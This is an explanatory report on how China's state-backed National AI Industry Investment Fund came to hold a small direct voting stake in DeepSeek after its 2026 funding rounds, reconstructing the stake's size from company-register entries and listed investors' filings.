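# The Chinese state AI fund's voting stake in DeepSeek

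## The June 2026 funding round and the terms needed to understand it

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round with outside investors, worth about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). One of those investors was China's National AI Industry Investment Fund (the AI fund), a state-backed partnership. The AI fund paid about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) for a stake that works out to roughly 0.28% of the company. According to press accounts, it also got a vote in DeepSeek, while Tencent, which invested ten times as much, did not.

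Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and still runs it. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and use. Its release set off a sell-off in chip shares that briefly took 15% off Nvidia's market value, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026). In April 2026, the shareholder register showed that Liang held 34% of DeepSeek in his own name and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 66%, although press accounts often call the company a subsidiary of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang also founded. Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* puts Liang's effective ownership at 84.3%, including what he owned through other entities. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment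 talks* puts the share he controlled at 89.5%. The higher figure may include shares he controlled but did not own, and on either figure nobody could outvote him.

For three years DeepSeek took no outside money because High-Flyer's profits were enough and Liang was wary of what investors would want. The models were open and free to use, and he hesitated to accept money that might change that, according to a Wall Street Journal report that GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* summarised in 2025. Accounts differ on why he changed his mind in 2026. The Financial Times reported that he at first wanted only a nominal sum, enough to put a price on his researchers' stock options and make the researchers harder for rivals to poach. Liu pointed to rising training costs and to departures for ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Information, a technology news site, traced the decision to alarm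 at Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. These accounts are reasonably compatible, since the round began at the small size needed to price the options and grew to the very large size needed to keep up with Anthropic.

### The talks, April to June 2026

News broke on 17 April that DeepSeek was in talks to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. These figures come from The Financial Express' *DeepSeek raising funds at $10b valuation* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of a story in The Information. Within a week the valuation under discussion had passed $20 billion, and Tencent and Alibaba were both in talks.

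The first reports of possible state investment in DeepSeek appeared on 6 May and disagreed about which fund was involved. Four people told the Financial Times that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state semiconductor investor commonly known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. The same day, Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) cited one source who named the AI fund as a possible lead investor, and others who spoke of a valuation of up to $50 billion and a raise of $3 billion to $4 billion. The two funds are separate legal entities, but Reuters describes the Big Fund as the AI fund's main backer, so the mix-up is understandable.

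Some of the coverage was premature. On 19 May, four weeks before the round closed, Fortune (2026) wrote, "The check came from the Chinese government." The plan had already shifted away from a state-led round by then. On 8 May The Information had reported that Liang meant to write the largest cheque himself, in a round that might now reach 50 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) noted that the Big Fund did not lead the final round. Liang supplied nearly half the money.

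DeepSeek could be selective about its other investors. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), a newsletter piece, is the fullest account of the selection, though it relies on unnamed investors and some hearsay. By that account, DeepSeek worked from a list of acceptable funds, insisted on a structure purely in yuan and at first set a minimum of 5 billion yuan per investor. Few Chinese venture funds can put even 3 billion yuan into one deal, so DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion. In mid-May the investors, most of whom had never met Liang, joined a four-hour online meeting. He told them that DeepSeek would pursue only artificial general intelligence, and his firmest demand was that they not poach his staff.

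By early June the AI fund, NetEase and JD.com were in final talks to invest, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026). The Information reported the close on 16 June, Beijing time, at a valuation above $50 billion. In two months the valuation had risen fivefold and the size of the round about twenty-five-fold. An investment of 1 billion yuan would have covered half of the round DeepSeek was discussing in April, but only a fiftieth of the June round.

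### Who paid, and on what terms

TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the contributions that most accounts repeat. The last column compares each contribution with a round of 51 billion yuan.

| Investor | Reported contribution (billion yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | 20 | 39% |
| Tencent, internet company | 10 | 20% |
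| CATL, battery maker | 5 | 10% |
| JD.com, online retailer | 3 | 6% |
| NetEase, games company | 3 | 6% |
| IDG Capital, investment firm | 3 | 6% |
| The AI fund | 1 | 2% |

These sums add up to 45 billion. According to the newsletter piece, part of the remainder came from Monolith, a young venture firm that put in 3 billion. The piece also includes the investment firm Zhengxin Valley on the final list. It gives the AI fund's contribution more exactly as 980 million yuan, and suggests that the fund gave up part of its allotment, some of which went to Monolith. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, a November recap by 郑 (2026) on a Hangzhou news site, also gives the lower figure. Either figure is below the minimum of 1.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek had reportedly set for everyone else.

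Public money also reached DeepSeek through investors other than the AI fund. According to the newsletter, state-owned investors from Xiamen and Ordos backed CATL's affiliated venture fund, and others from Zhejiang and Shanghai backed Monolith. The AI fund's investment differed from these in its form.

The other outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership holds the DeepSeek shares. The investors get no vote and may not sell for five years. They were not expected to get board seats either, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Information. In return, they receive a share in the gains, access to financial information and priority in any later round, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. Liang's team checked the identity of the backers behind every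 participating fund, a person familiar with the deal told TMTPost for *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026).

The AI fund alone invested directly in DeepSeek. It kept its voting rights and is free to sell without waiting five years.

### Where the terms come from

All these accounts of the AI fund's special treatment trace back to The Information's story of 16 June, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters relayed the terms the same day in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify them or reach DeepSeek. The Wall Street Journal also had sources on the round, and its version, as summarized in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, also includes the partnership, the five-year wait and the lack of votes.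 The general structure is therefore better attested than the AI fund's exception to it.

A month after the round closed, DeepSeek had still not publicly announced or detailed it, according to Baptista (2026), who reported on one of the few documents with information about it. In that stock-exchange filing, the listed company Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund in which its subsidiary had invested paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That price implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company, whereas Jiang's source had said about 400 billion. The press figures for the valuation are therefore approximate, and so is any stake calculated from them. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), a Bloomberg article from July, also lists the AI fund among the backers, and the fund's participation is not in serious doubt.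 Its exact rights are less certain, and knowing how ownership and votes work in a deal of this kind helps show which of them outsiders can check.

### Shares, votes and partnerships in a small invented company

Suppose a Chinese robot maker called Heron has registered capital of 1 million yuan, all in the founder's name. *Registered capital* is the capital recorded for a Chinese company in the public register. It determines ownership percentages, so whoever holds a tenth of it owns a tenth of the company.

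Heron now raises 20 million yuan. The founder and the investors agree on a price of 80 yuan for each yuan of new registered capital, so the 20 million buys 250,000 yuan of new registered capital and raises the total to 1.25 million. Heron can spend the whole 20 million, but only the 250,000 counts as registered capital. A state fund pays 1 million yuan and takes its shares directly. The other investors pay 19 million into a partnership, which takes the rest of the new shares.

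| Holder | Paid in the round (yuan) | Registered capital (yuan) | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0 | 1,000,000 | 80% | Founder |
| Partnership | 19,000,000 | 237,500 | 19% | Founder |
| State fund | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 1% | State fund |

The *post-money valuation* is the value of the whole company at the price of the round, including the new money. Investors paid 20 million yuan for 20% of Heron, so its post-money valuation is 100 million yuan. Heron was worth 80 million at the same price before the money arrived. Confusing the two values distorts any estimate of a stake, because 1 million yuan is 1% of the first and 1.25% of the second.

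A *shareholder's vote* is a say in the decisions that a company's owners make together, such as choosing directors or changing the company's articles. Votes are normally proportional to stakes unless the articles provide otherwise, so the state fund casts 1% of the votes at Heron. The partnership's 19% also carries votes. The *general partner* runs a limited partnership and decides how to vote the shares it holds. The *limited partners* supply money and share in the gains but don't run the partnership. The founder, who owns 80% of Heron, is also the general partner and therefore casts 99% of the votes. The limited partners cast none, although they paid nineteen times as much as the state fund.

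A *lock-up* is a period in which an investor is not allowed to sell. If Heron's limited partners have agreed to a five-year lock-up, they can't sell after a bad third year, even if they disagree with the founder's decisions. The state fund has no lock-up, so it can sell as soon as it finds a buyer.

DeepSeek's own records show the same features at a larger scale. In April 2026 Liang paid 5 million yuan to raise its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan (about $2.2 million), while investors were discussing a valuation of $10 billion. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengli holds shares for the first round's investors. Liang owns 99% of its general partner, a consulting company called Hangzhou Chengce, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. A general partner can control a partnership with almost no money in it. DeepSeek raised a second round in the autumn through a sister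 partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. Hangzhou Chengce's share of that partnership fell in that round from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but it remained in control.

The reported voting terms reflect ordinary share ownership. The AI fund has a vote in DeepSeek because it is a shareholder, while investors who came in through Hangzhou Chengli are not shareholders and have no vote. Anyone can check this in the register of shareholders. The lock-up, the access to financial information and any private promises between Liang and the AI fund are in contracts that neither side has published. The only evidence that the AI fund is exempt from the lock-up is still The Information's two sources.

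At Heron, the founder wins any vote by 99 to 1. The AI fund holds less than 1% of DeepSeek, and Liang controls nearly all the rest. The fund cannot win a contested vote against him, yet it took its shares in the only form that carries a vote, which raises the question of what a direct vote gives the state.

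## Who owns and runs the national AI fund

The AI fund is registered as 国家人工智能产业投资基金合伙企业（有限合伙）, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund Partnership. The characters in brackets mean "limited partnership", so the fund has a general partner and at least one limited partner. China's public company register lists the partners under the fund's full Chinese name, as do commercial services that draw on the register, such as Qichacha and Tianyancha. Tracing each partner's owners in the same way leads, after a few steps, to a ministry, a state bank or a city government.

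### From the registered name to the ministries

The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, which drew on Qichacha, dates the fund's approval to 17 January 2025 and puts its registered capital at 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). 田 (2025), in *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间*, gives 20 January, but that was the day the news reached the press. The fund's two partners are Big Fund III, which is the third phase of the Big Fund and a separate company, and Guozhi Investment, a fund manager in Shanghai.

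*China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Big Fund III is the fund's only limited partner and supplies 60 billion yuan. That leaves about 60 million yuan, or 0.1% of the total, for Guozhi. Guozhi must therefore be the general partner, since the fund is required to have one and there is no other partner. *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) reports that Guozhi also manages the fund.

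The state has therefore used the same arrangement as Liang. Guozhi runs the AI fund, though it put in only 0.1% of the money, and normally casts the fund's vote at DeepSeek. Big Fund III may still have a say, because a partner that contributes 99.9% of the capital can ask for the right to approve large deals or replace the manager. Any such rights would be in the partnership agreement, which is private.

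Big Fund III dates from May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan of capital, about 17% of which goes to the AI fund. The Ministry of Finance is Big Fund III's largest shareholder, according to Fortune (2024). TrendForce counts 19 shareholders, including the investment arm of the China Development Bank, four large commercial banks and Shanghai Guosheng Group, an investment company owned by the city of Shanghai. The general partner, Guozhi, is also under a Shanghai state-asset manager, according to The Standard.

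The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) and the Ministry of Finance jointly established the fund, as Ma and Tan (2025) reported from a government news conference in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. Cao writes that the fund was set up under the two ministries' guidance. They are the ministries most closely associated with the fund, but neither is a partner in it. The Ministry of Finance has money in the fund through Big Fund III. The industry ministry's influence doesn't come from ownership, so the register doesn't show it, but its officials are the ones who have presented the fund to the public.

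| Body | Connection to the AI fund | Money in the fund (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Guozhi Investment | General partner and manager | About 0.06 |
| Big Fund III | Only limited partner | 60 |
| Ministry of Finance | Co-founder; largest shareholder of Big Fund III | Indirect |
| Industry ministry | Co-founder; guides the fund | None as a partner |

The partners have committed the 60.06 billion but may not have paid all of it in. The gap can be large in Chinese state funds. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the Ministry of Finance launched in 2017, has a planned size of 100 billion yuan but paid-in capital of 30.1 billion, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an October tally of three state funds' AI investments.

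### Purpose and exit

In April 2025 an industry ministry official told a conference in Shenzhen that the fund would buy shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain, from computing power and algorithms to data and applications. He singled out embodied AI, meaning systems that act in the physical world, often as robots. The fund was to "invest early, invest small", in Zhang's translation, and to favour cutting-edge work.

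This slogan is hardly specific to the AI fund. Nearly the same words appear in the aims of a provincial seed fund in Fujian (姚, 2026, *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*) and in Shanghai's guidance for the funds of its own state companies. DeepSeek also fits the slogan badly, because it had already shaken world markets and investors valued it at about 350 billion yuan. Only the slogan's preference for cutting-edge work can explain the purchase.

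Chinese state funds commonly let an investment committee choose their investments. At 马鞍山市智创股权投资基金, a public fund in the city of Ma'anshan that invests through smaller funds, the committee must agree unanimously before the fund provides more than a fifth of the money in any one of them. The national AI fund probably has a committee too, but there is no public account of who sits on it or whether ministry officials can stop a deal.

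The fund's 13-year term runs to early 2038, by which time it would normally have sold its holdings and paid the proceeds to its partners. No target return is public. The industry ministry's official called the fund "patient capital", and its long term fits that description. Even a five-year lock-up at DeepSeek would end in 2031, more than six years before the fund's term does.

The fund protects itself against holding shares it can't sell. In September 2026 the fund agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan in Kling AI, the video-generation business of the internet company Kuaishou, and got redemption rights, TechNode reported. These rights let an investor hand its shares back for cash if a promised event doesn't happen. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion*, investors who had joined Kling's round earlier can demand a buy-back if the business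 has not gone public by 30 October 2031. The AI fund probably has the same deadline.

Press accounts mention no such right at DeepSeek. They report only that the AI fund can sell when it likes, a freedom that is worth less in a bad year because the fund would have to find its own buyer.

There is also no sign that the fund normally takes board seats. Neither the notices of its entry into smaller companies nor the reports on Kling mention any. This is fairly weak evidence, because such notices are only a few lines long and usually cover just shareholders and capital. The fund's larger stakes would be a better test, because a larger investor has a stronger claim to a board seat.

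### What else the fund has bought

Officials have never published a list of the fund's investments. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the fund had backed a batch of good projects but did not name them. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) counted three direct investments disclosed by then: DeepSeek, Kling and the model developer Moonshot.

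The October tally from 战投观察 is broader, combining press reports with the company register, which lists the fund as a shareholder whether or not anyone announces the deal. By this count the fund had made about 16 investments, ten of them listed in the register, and none of the companies had gone public since the fund invested. The tally is unofficial, but outsiders can check the ten registered investments.

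The fund's stakes are small, though most of those whose size is known are larger than its stake in DeepSeek. The fund holds 8.95% of the security company Chaitin Technology and 3.81% of the robot maker Deep Robotics.

For some companies, the register shows only an upper limit on the fund's stake. In July 2026 the fund became a shareholder of Aijie Kexin, a Beijing chip designer whose registered capital rose at the same time from 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026). If the fund bought only new shares, it owns at most about 2.4%. The fund has kept investing since the October count. 新浪网's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026) reports that in November it became a shareholder of Shiyuan Technology, a Shenzhen software company founded in 2022. The fund and other investors together received new shares amounting to about 15% of the company.

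An investment of 1 billion yuan is small relative to the fund's total capital. The more exact figure of 980 million yuan is 1.6% of the fund's 60.06 billion yuan.

The purchase looks much bigger relative to the fund's spending so far. According to the tally, disclosed spending over 21 months was about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund's size. DeepSeek accounts for 18% of that spending. Excluding DeepSeek and Kling leaves about 3 billion yuan for some 14 other deals, or a little over 200 million each. The true average is higher because some amounts are missing, including what the fund paid in Moonshot's round. DeepSeek was still probably one of the fund's larger purchases, although the stake was one of its smallest by percentage.

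### Names that lead to the wrong fund

In June, after the May talks, some articles still mistakenly called the investor the Big Fund instead of the AI fund. On the day the round closed, TMTPost called the way the state had invested murky. Company records from July confirm that the shareholder is the AI fund.

Mistaking the Big Fund for the shareholder is a minor error about the source of the money, because 99.9% of the AI fund's capital comes from Big Fund III. The mistake matters more for control and purpose, because the AI fund has its own general partner and may invest only in AI, whereas the Big Fund exists to build up China's chip industry. The Big Fund is also far larger, so a reader who makes this mistake will overestimate how much money is available to support the stake.

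The state venture capital guidance fund is separate from the national AI fund, with different founders and sources of money. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced the guidance fund in March 2025. It is to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, whose title could describe either fund. The guidance fund's planned size is about 17 times the AI fund's, and it also covers other advanced technology.

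Translation causes a third confusion. Some English versions call the AI fund a "development fund", but its registered name contains the word for investment (投资), not development. 财新网 shortens the name to "China AI Investment Fund" in Chinese, and 战投观察 calls the fund Guozhitou, which is the name of its manager. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which took part in Kling's July round, has a similar name but is a different investor. When two English reports seem to disagree, checking the full Chinese name usually resolves the difference.

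### How far the state is one investor

Chinese AI companies receive state money from many investors with different aims. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, has a fund of 26 billion yuan. 战投观察 describes the fund as a way to fill gaps in China Mobile's own supply chain, with financial return as a secondary aim. After investing, China Mobile often develops products jointly with the company it has backed. China Telecom set up an AI fund with a central state-enterprise fund in June 2026, according to 证券时报's *中国电信、央企战新产发基金等成立人工智能产业私募基金*.

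Local governments mostly want to attract companies or keep them. The Ma'anshan fund requires the smaller funds it backs to invest at least 1.2 times its contribution in firms from Yushan, a district of the city. A company from elsewhere counts towards this quota if it moves its registration to the district and promises to stay for five years. Shenyang's AI fund must serve the city's established industries, such as machinery and cars. Local governments also compete on fund size. In February 2025, Beijing announced a 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, larger than the national fund. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that central and local government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over the past decade. These funds operate even in poorer regions that private investors avoid.

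A city government such as Ma'anshan's or Shenyang's would have wanted something like a new headquarters or a factory from DeepSeek, which the AI fund has no obvious reason to ask for. But the AI fund also has local ties. It is based in Shanghai's Xuhui district, and its manager is one of the city's state companies. In April 2026 Shanghai's state-asset regulator (上海市国资委) urged the companies it supervises to build their funds around the leading industries of the city's districts (*关于进一步推动市国资委监管企业私募股权投资基金高质量发展的指导意见*, 2026). It is unclear how far that guidance binds Guozhi, which manages national money.

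The two founding ministries could also differ over DeepSeek. The industry ministry's job is to spread AI through Chinese industry, and free, open models help with that even if DeepSeek earns nothing from them. The Ministry of Finance and the banks in Big Fund III have capital at stake and more reason to care about profits and a stock-market listing. If Liang asked shareholders to approve a plan that would help Chinese industry but lower the share price, Guozhi would have to decide whose wishes to follow. The local governments whose money reached DeepSeek through other investors would have no vote on the plan.

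## Working out the size of the stake from public records

The weight of the AI fund's vote depends first on how many shares it holds. DeepSeek has never published that number, but outsiders can calculate it from two kinds of record. The company register lists each shareholder's stake but no price. Listed companies that invested indirectly give the price in their stock-exchange filings.

### What the register shows and what it omits

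China's official company register, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, is a free government website. A search for DeepSeek's registered name, 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, brings up its registered capital, its shareholders and the dates of changes. Most press reports take the same data from Qichacha or Tianyancha and round it, but the last few thousand yuan make a difference for a stake this small. The official site gives DeepSeek's capital to the last yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

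The register lists each shareholder's subscription, which is the registered capital it has committed to contribute. Anything an investor pays above that goes into the company's reserves and does not appear in the register. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's November filing does not give the size of the financing.

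The register also omits private agreements. It does not mention that first-round investors had priority in later rounds, but *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites someone close to the second round who said they had the first right to buy the new shares.

According to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), DeepSeek's registered capital grew from 1 million yuan in 2023 to only about 16.4 million in the summer of 2026. Investors valued the company at about 350 billion yuan at that time.

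### The July entry

The first round appeared in the company register on 14 July 2026, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to 16,447,496 yuan, and Hangzhou Chengli (the holding partnership for the round's investors) and the AI fund became shareholders. The percentages below come from 叶's *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (2026), and the last column converts them into yuan.

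| Shareholder | Before | After | Registered capital after (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 66% | 60.19% | 9,900,000 |
| Liang Wenfeng | 34% | 31.01% | 5,100,000 |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 0 | 8.52% | About 1,401,500 |
| The AI fund | 0 | 0.28% | About 46,000 |

The two old shareholders' percentages fell, but the amounts they held did not change. Both 66% of 15 million yuan and 60.19% of 16.45 million yuan come to 9.9 million yuan. So neither shareholder bought or sold shares in July. The newcomers received new shares and paid DeepSeek for them.

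The AI fund's shares amount to about 46,000 yuan ($6,800) of registered capital. According to press accounts, it paid about 1 billion. Checking whether the two figures are consistent requires a second source.

### Checking the stake against the Korrun filing

That source is the July filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. The Monolith fund placed all of its 2.90 billion yuan in Hangzhou Chengli and thereby came to own 0.8265% of DeepSeek indirectly, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). Korrun withheld DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit as trade secrets, but the price and the percentage are enough for the calculation:

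1. If 0.8265% of DeepSeek cost 2.90 billion yuan, the whole company was worth 2.90 billion ÷ 0.008265, or 350.88 billion yuan ($51.8 billion). Baptista arrived at the same figure.
2. At that valuation, 1 billion yuan buys 1 ÷ 350.88, or 0.285% of the company.
3. The more exact contribution of 980 million yuan buys 0.279%.

Both results agree with the register's 0.28%. The intermediate figure also matches the percentage in Korrun's filing almost exactly. 叶 reports that the Monolith fund owned 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli, and Chengli owned 8.52% of DeepSeek, which gives the fund an indirect stake of 0.826% in DeepSeek.

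Other reports support the valuation. The Financial Times had earlier reported a valuation of $52 billion after the round, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026), and Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also puts it above 350 billion yuan. Some Chinese reports give a range of 320 billion to 350 billion yuan. The lower end comes from By-Health, a listed company that paid 130 million yuan for what it called 0.04% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 325 billion. But By-Health rounded its percentage. At Korrun's price, 130 million yuan buys 0.037%, which rounds to 0.04%, so the two filings don't conflict.

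A longer Reuters story carried by the American radio station WDEZ raised a better objection to the valuation. The filings do not specify whether the investors bought new shares, existing shares or securities with different rights. The July entry shows that the shares were new, which resolves part of the objection. But the rights did differ, because Korrun's money is in the partnership, without the vote and the freedom to sell that the AI fund reportedly has. Shares with better rights might well have cost more, in which case Korrun's price would be the wrong basis for valuing the AI fund's stake.

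The fund seems to have paid the same price per share as everyone else. If it had paid 10% more, its 980 million yuan would have bought only about 0.25% of DeepSeek, but the register lists 0.28%. Because that figure is rounded, the fund's price could have been up to about 2% higher or lower than the others'. The fund therefore paid little or nothing extra for its vote, unless it gave DeepSeek something other than money.

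The records also fit a contribution of 980 million yuan from the fund better than the usual figure of 1 billion, which is probably the same sum rounded up. At the price Korrun paid, each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital cost about 21,333 yuan, so the 1,447,496 yuan of new capital cost 30.88 billion. Hangzhou Chengli's part was about 29.9 billion, since the Monolith fund's 2.90 billion was 9.70% of it. This leaves 980 million for the AI fund, though the remainder could be anywhere from 970 million to just under 1 billion because the 9.70% is rounded.

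The AI fund's stake is small even compared with those of companies with no special standing in the round. Jiu'an Medical, a listed company, invested 750 million yuan in DeepSeek through a Hong Kong subsidiary, according to 证券时报. At Korrun's price, that would give it an indirect stake of 0.21%, about three-quarters the size of the AI fund's.

### Why the July entry accounts for only 31 billion yuan

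The first round was worth about 51 billion yuan, but the shares issued in July cost about 31 billion. The 20 billion difference equals Liang's reported contribution.

His money did not go into Hangzhou Chengli. Tencent held just over 33% of that partnership, CATL and an affiliated investment firm about 17%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG about 10% each, according to 敖 (2026) in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*. Monolith had 9.7%, and two smaller investment firms, Shixiang and Zhengxin Valley, had 5% each. These shares add up to nearly 100%. They also fit the reported contributions, since a third of 29.9 billion is about 10 billion, the sum Tencent put in.

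Liang did not buy shares in his own name in July either. His subscription stayed at 5.1 million yuan of registered capital, whereas 20 billion yuan at the round's price would have bought him another 937,500 yuan.

DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026) records an April increase in registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, which is the likeliest match for Liang's 20 billion yuan. All 5 million yuan of new capital went to Liang personally, raising his stake from 1% to 34%. The register would look the same whether he paid only the 5 million or later added billions to the reserves for the same shares. If the 20 billion yuan was for those shares, he paid about 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, less than a fifth of the price that outside investors paid in June.

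The valuation gives this explanation some support. At Korrun's price, the shares that existed before July were worth 320 billion yuan, which could be 300 billion for the company before the funding round plus 20 billion from Liang. Adding 30.88 billion from the other investors brings the company's value to 350.88 billion and the total raised to 50.88 billion, which matches the reported 51 billion after rounding.

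However, The Information reported only on 8 May that Liang meant to make the largest investment, so most of the money would have had to come several weeks after the shares. Liang could also have lent DeepSeek the money, or promised it without having paid it all yet. No public record shows which of these possibilities is correct.

The AI fund's percentage is the same in each case because ownership is based on registered capital. It would have been lower only if Liang had bought new shares at the July price, which would have increased the total and made the fund's 46,000 yuan 0.26% of it.

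### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan. It raised the target twice and ended with about 105.5 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026). The article dates the change in the register to 17 November, when registered capital rose from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707, an increase of 3,471,211.

Hangzhou Chengyan, the second round's holding partnership, was the only new shareholder. It took 3,438,974 yuan of the increase in registered capital, or 17.265% of the company, as 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported. The other 32,237 yuan went to somebody else.

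The price of those leftover shares can be worked out from what the partners of Hangzhou Chengyan paid. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, so the partnership raised about 104.5 billion in total. Monolith's reported 7.5 billion for 7.174% gives the same total. Dividing 104.5 billion by 3,438,974 gives about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. At that price, the leftover shares cost 980 million yuan.

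This appears to be what the AI fund paid in the first round. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the fund invested 1 billion yuan in the second round, the same amount as in the first. The match is exact if both figures are rounded in the same way.

Two more facts suggest that the AI fund bought the leftover shares directly. First, the fund is not among the 31 investors that joined the Hangzhou Chengyan partnership, and the percentages that 智东西 lists for them add up to 100%, so no investor is missing from the list. Second, the round was reportedly about 1 billion yuan larger than the amount the partnership raised, so that money came from outside the partnership. Since the register shows no other new shareholder, the buyer already held shares and must be the AI fund, Liang, Ningbo Cheng'en or Hangzhou Chengli. Of these, only the AI fund reportedly invested that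 much.

Some coverage suggests otherwise. TMTPost writes that all the second round's investors came in as limited partners, and 郭's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* likewise describes the money as going into the holding partnership without giving investors a vote. Both reports may have left out a purchase by an existing shareholder, which would not appear among the new names. But the AI fund could have invested through one of the 31 partners, several of which are funds with many backers. In that case, someone else bought the leftover shares, and the match with 980 million yuan is a coincidence.

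| | After July | After November, if the fund bought the leftover shares | After November, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's registered capital (yuan) | About 46,000 | About 78,000 | About 46,000 |
| DeepSeek's registered capital (yuan) | 16,447,496 | 19,918,707 | 19,918,707 |
| Direct stake | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.23% |

The last column shows the effect of *dilution*. When a company issues new shares to others, an existing shareholder keeps the same number of shares but owns a smaller part of the company. The AI fund could have kept its stake at 0.28% by spending about 295 million yuan in the second round. An investment of 980 million yuan, more than three times that amount, would have raised its stake by about two-fifths.

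The figure of 0.39% is a well-supported inference. Press accounts of the November entry give the new percentage for Hangzhou Chengyan but not for the AI fund. A subscription of about 78,000 yuan for the fund in the register's shareholder list would confirm the direct purchase, and one of about 46,000 would rule it out.

If the fund invested through somebody else's partnership, its economic interest would still be about 0.39%, but it would have a direct vote on only 0.23%.

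The second round's valuation is less certain than the stake. Most reports, including Yicai Global's, put it at 615.5 billion yuan after the new money. The price of 30,400 yuan gives 605.5 billion ($90 billion), or 500 billion before the round plus the 105.5 billion raised. The pre-round figure matches the target The Information reported in September. At the higher valuation, Tencent would have paid nearly 10.2 billion yuan for its share instead of the reported 10 billion. The higher valuation may be a mistake, but the fund's percentage is the same either way because it depends only on registered capital.

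The price of a DeepSeek share rose by about 42% between the two rounds, so the shares the AI fund bought for 980 million yuan in June were worth about 1.4 billion yuan on paper by November.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to confuse a share of the round with a share of the company. The AI fund supplied 2% of the money in the first round, a figure 智东西 also reports, citing The Information. Reading this as state ownership of 2% of DeepSeek overstates the fund's stake sevenfold. According to the same report, state investors supplied 27% of the second round. That is about 28.5 billion yuan, which bought less than 5% of the company, nearly all of it through the partnership without votes.

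A related error is to divide the whole first round by the valuation. That gives the new investors 14.5% of DeepSeek (51 billion out of 351 billion), but they got 8.8%, because Liang's 20 billion bought no shares in July.

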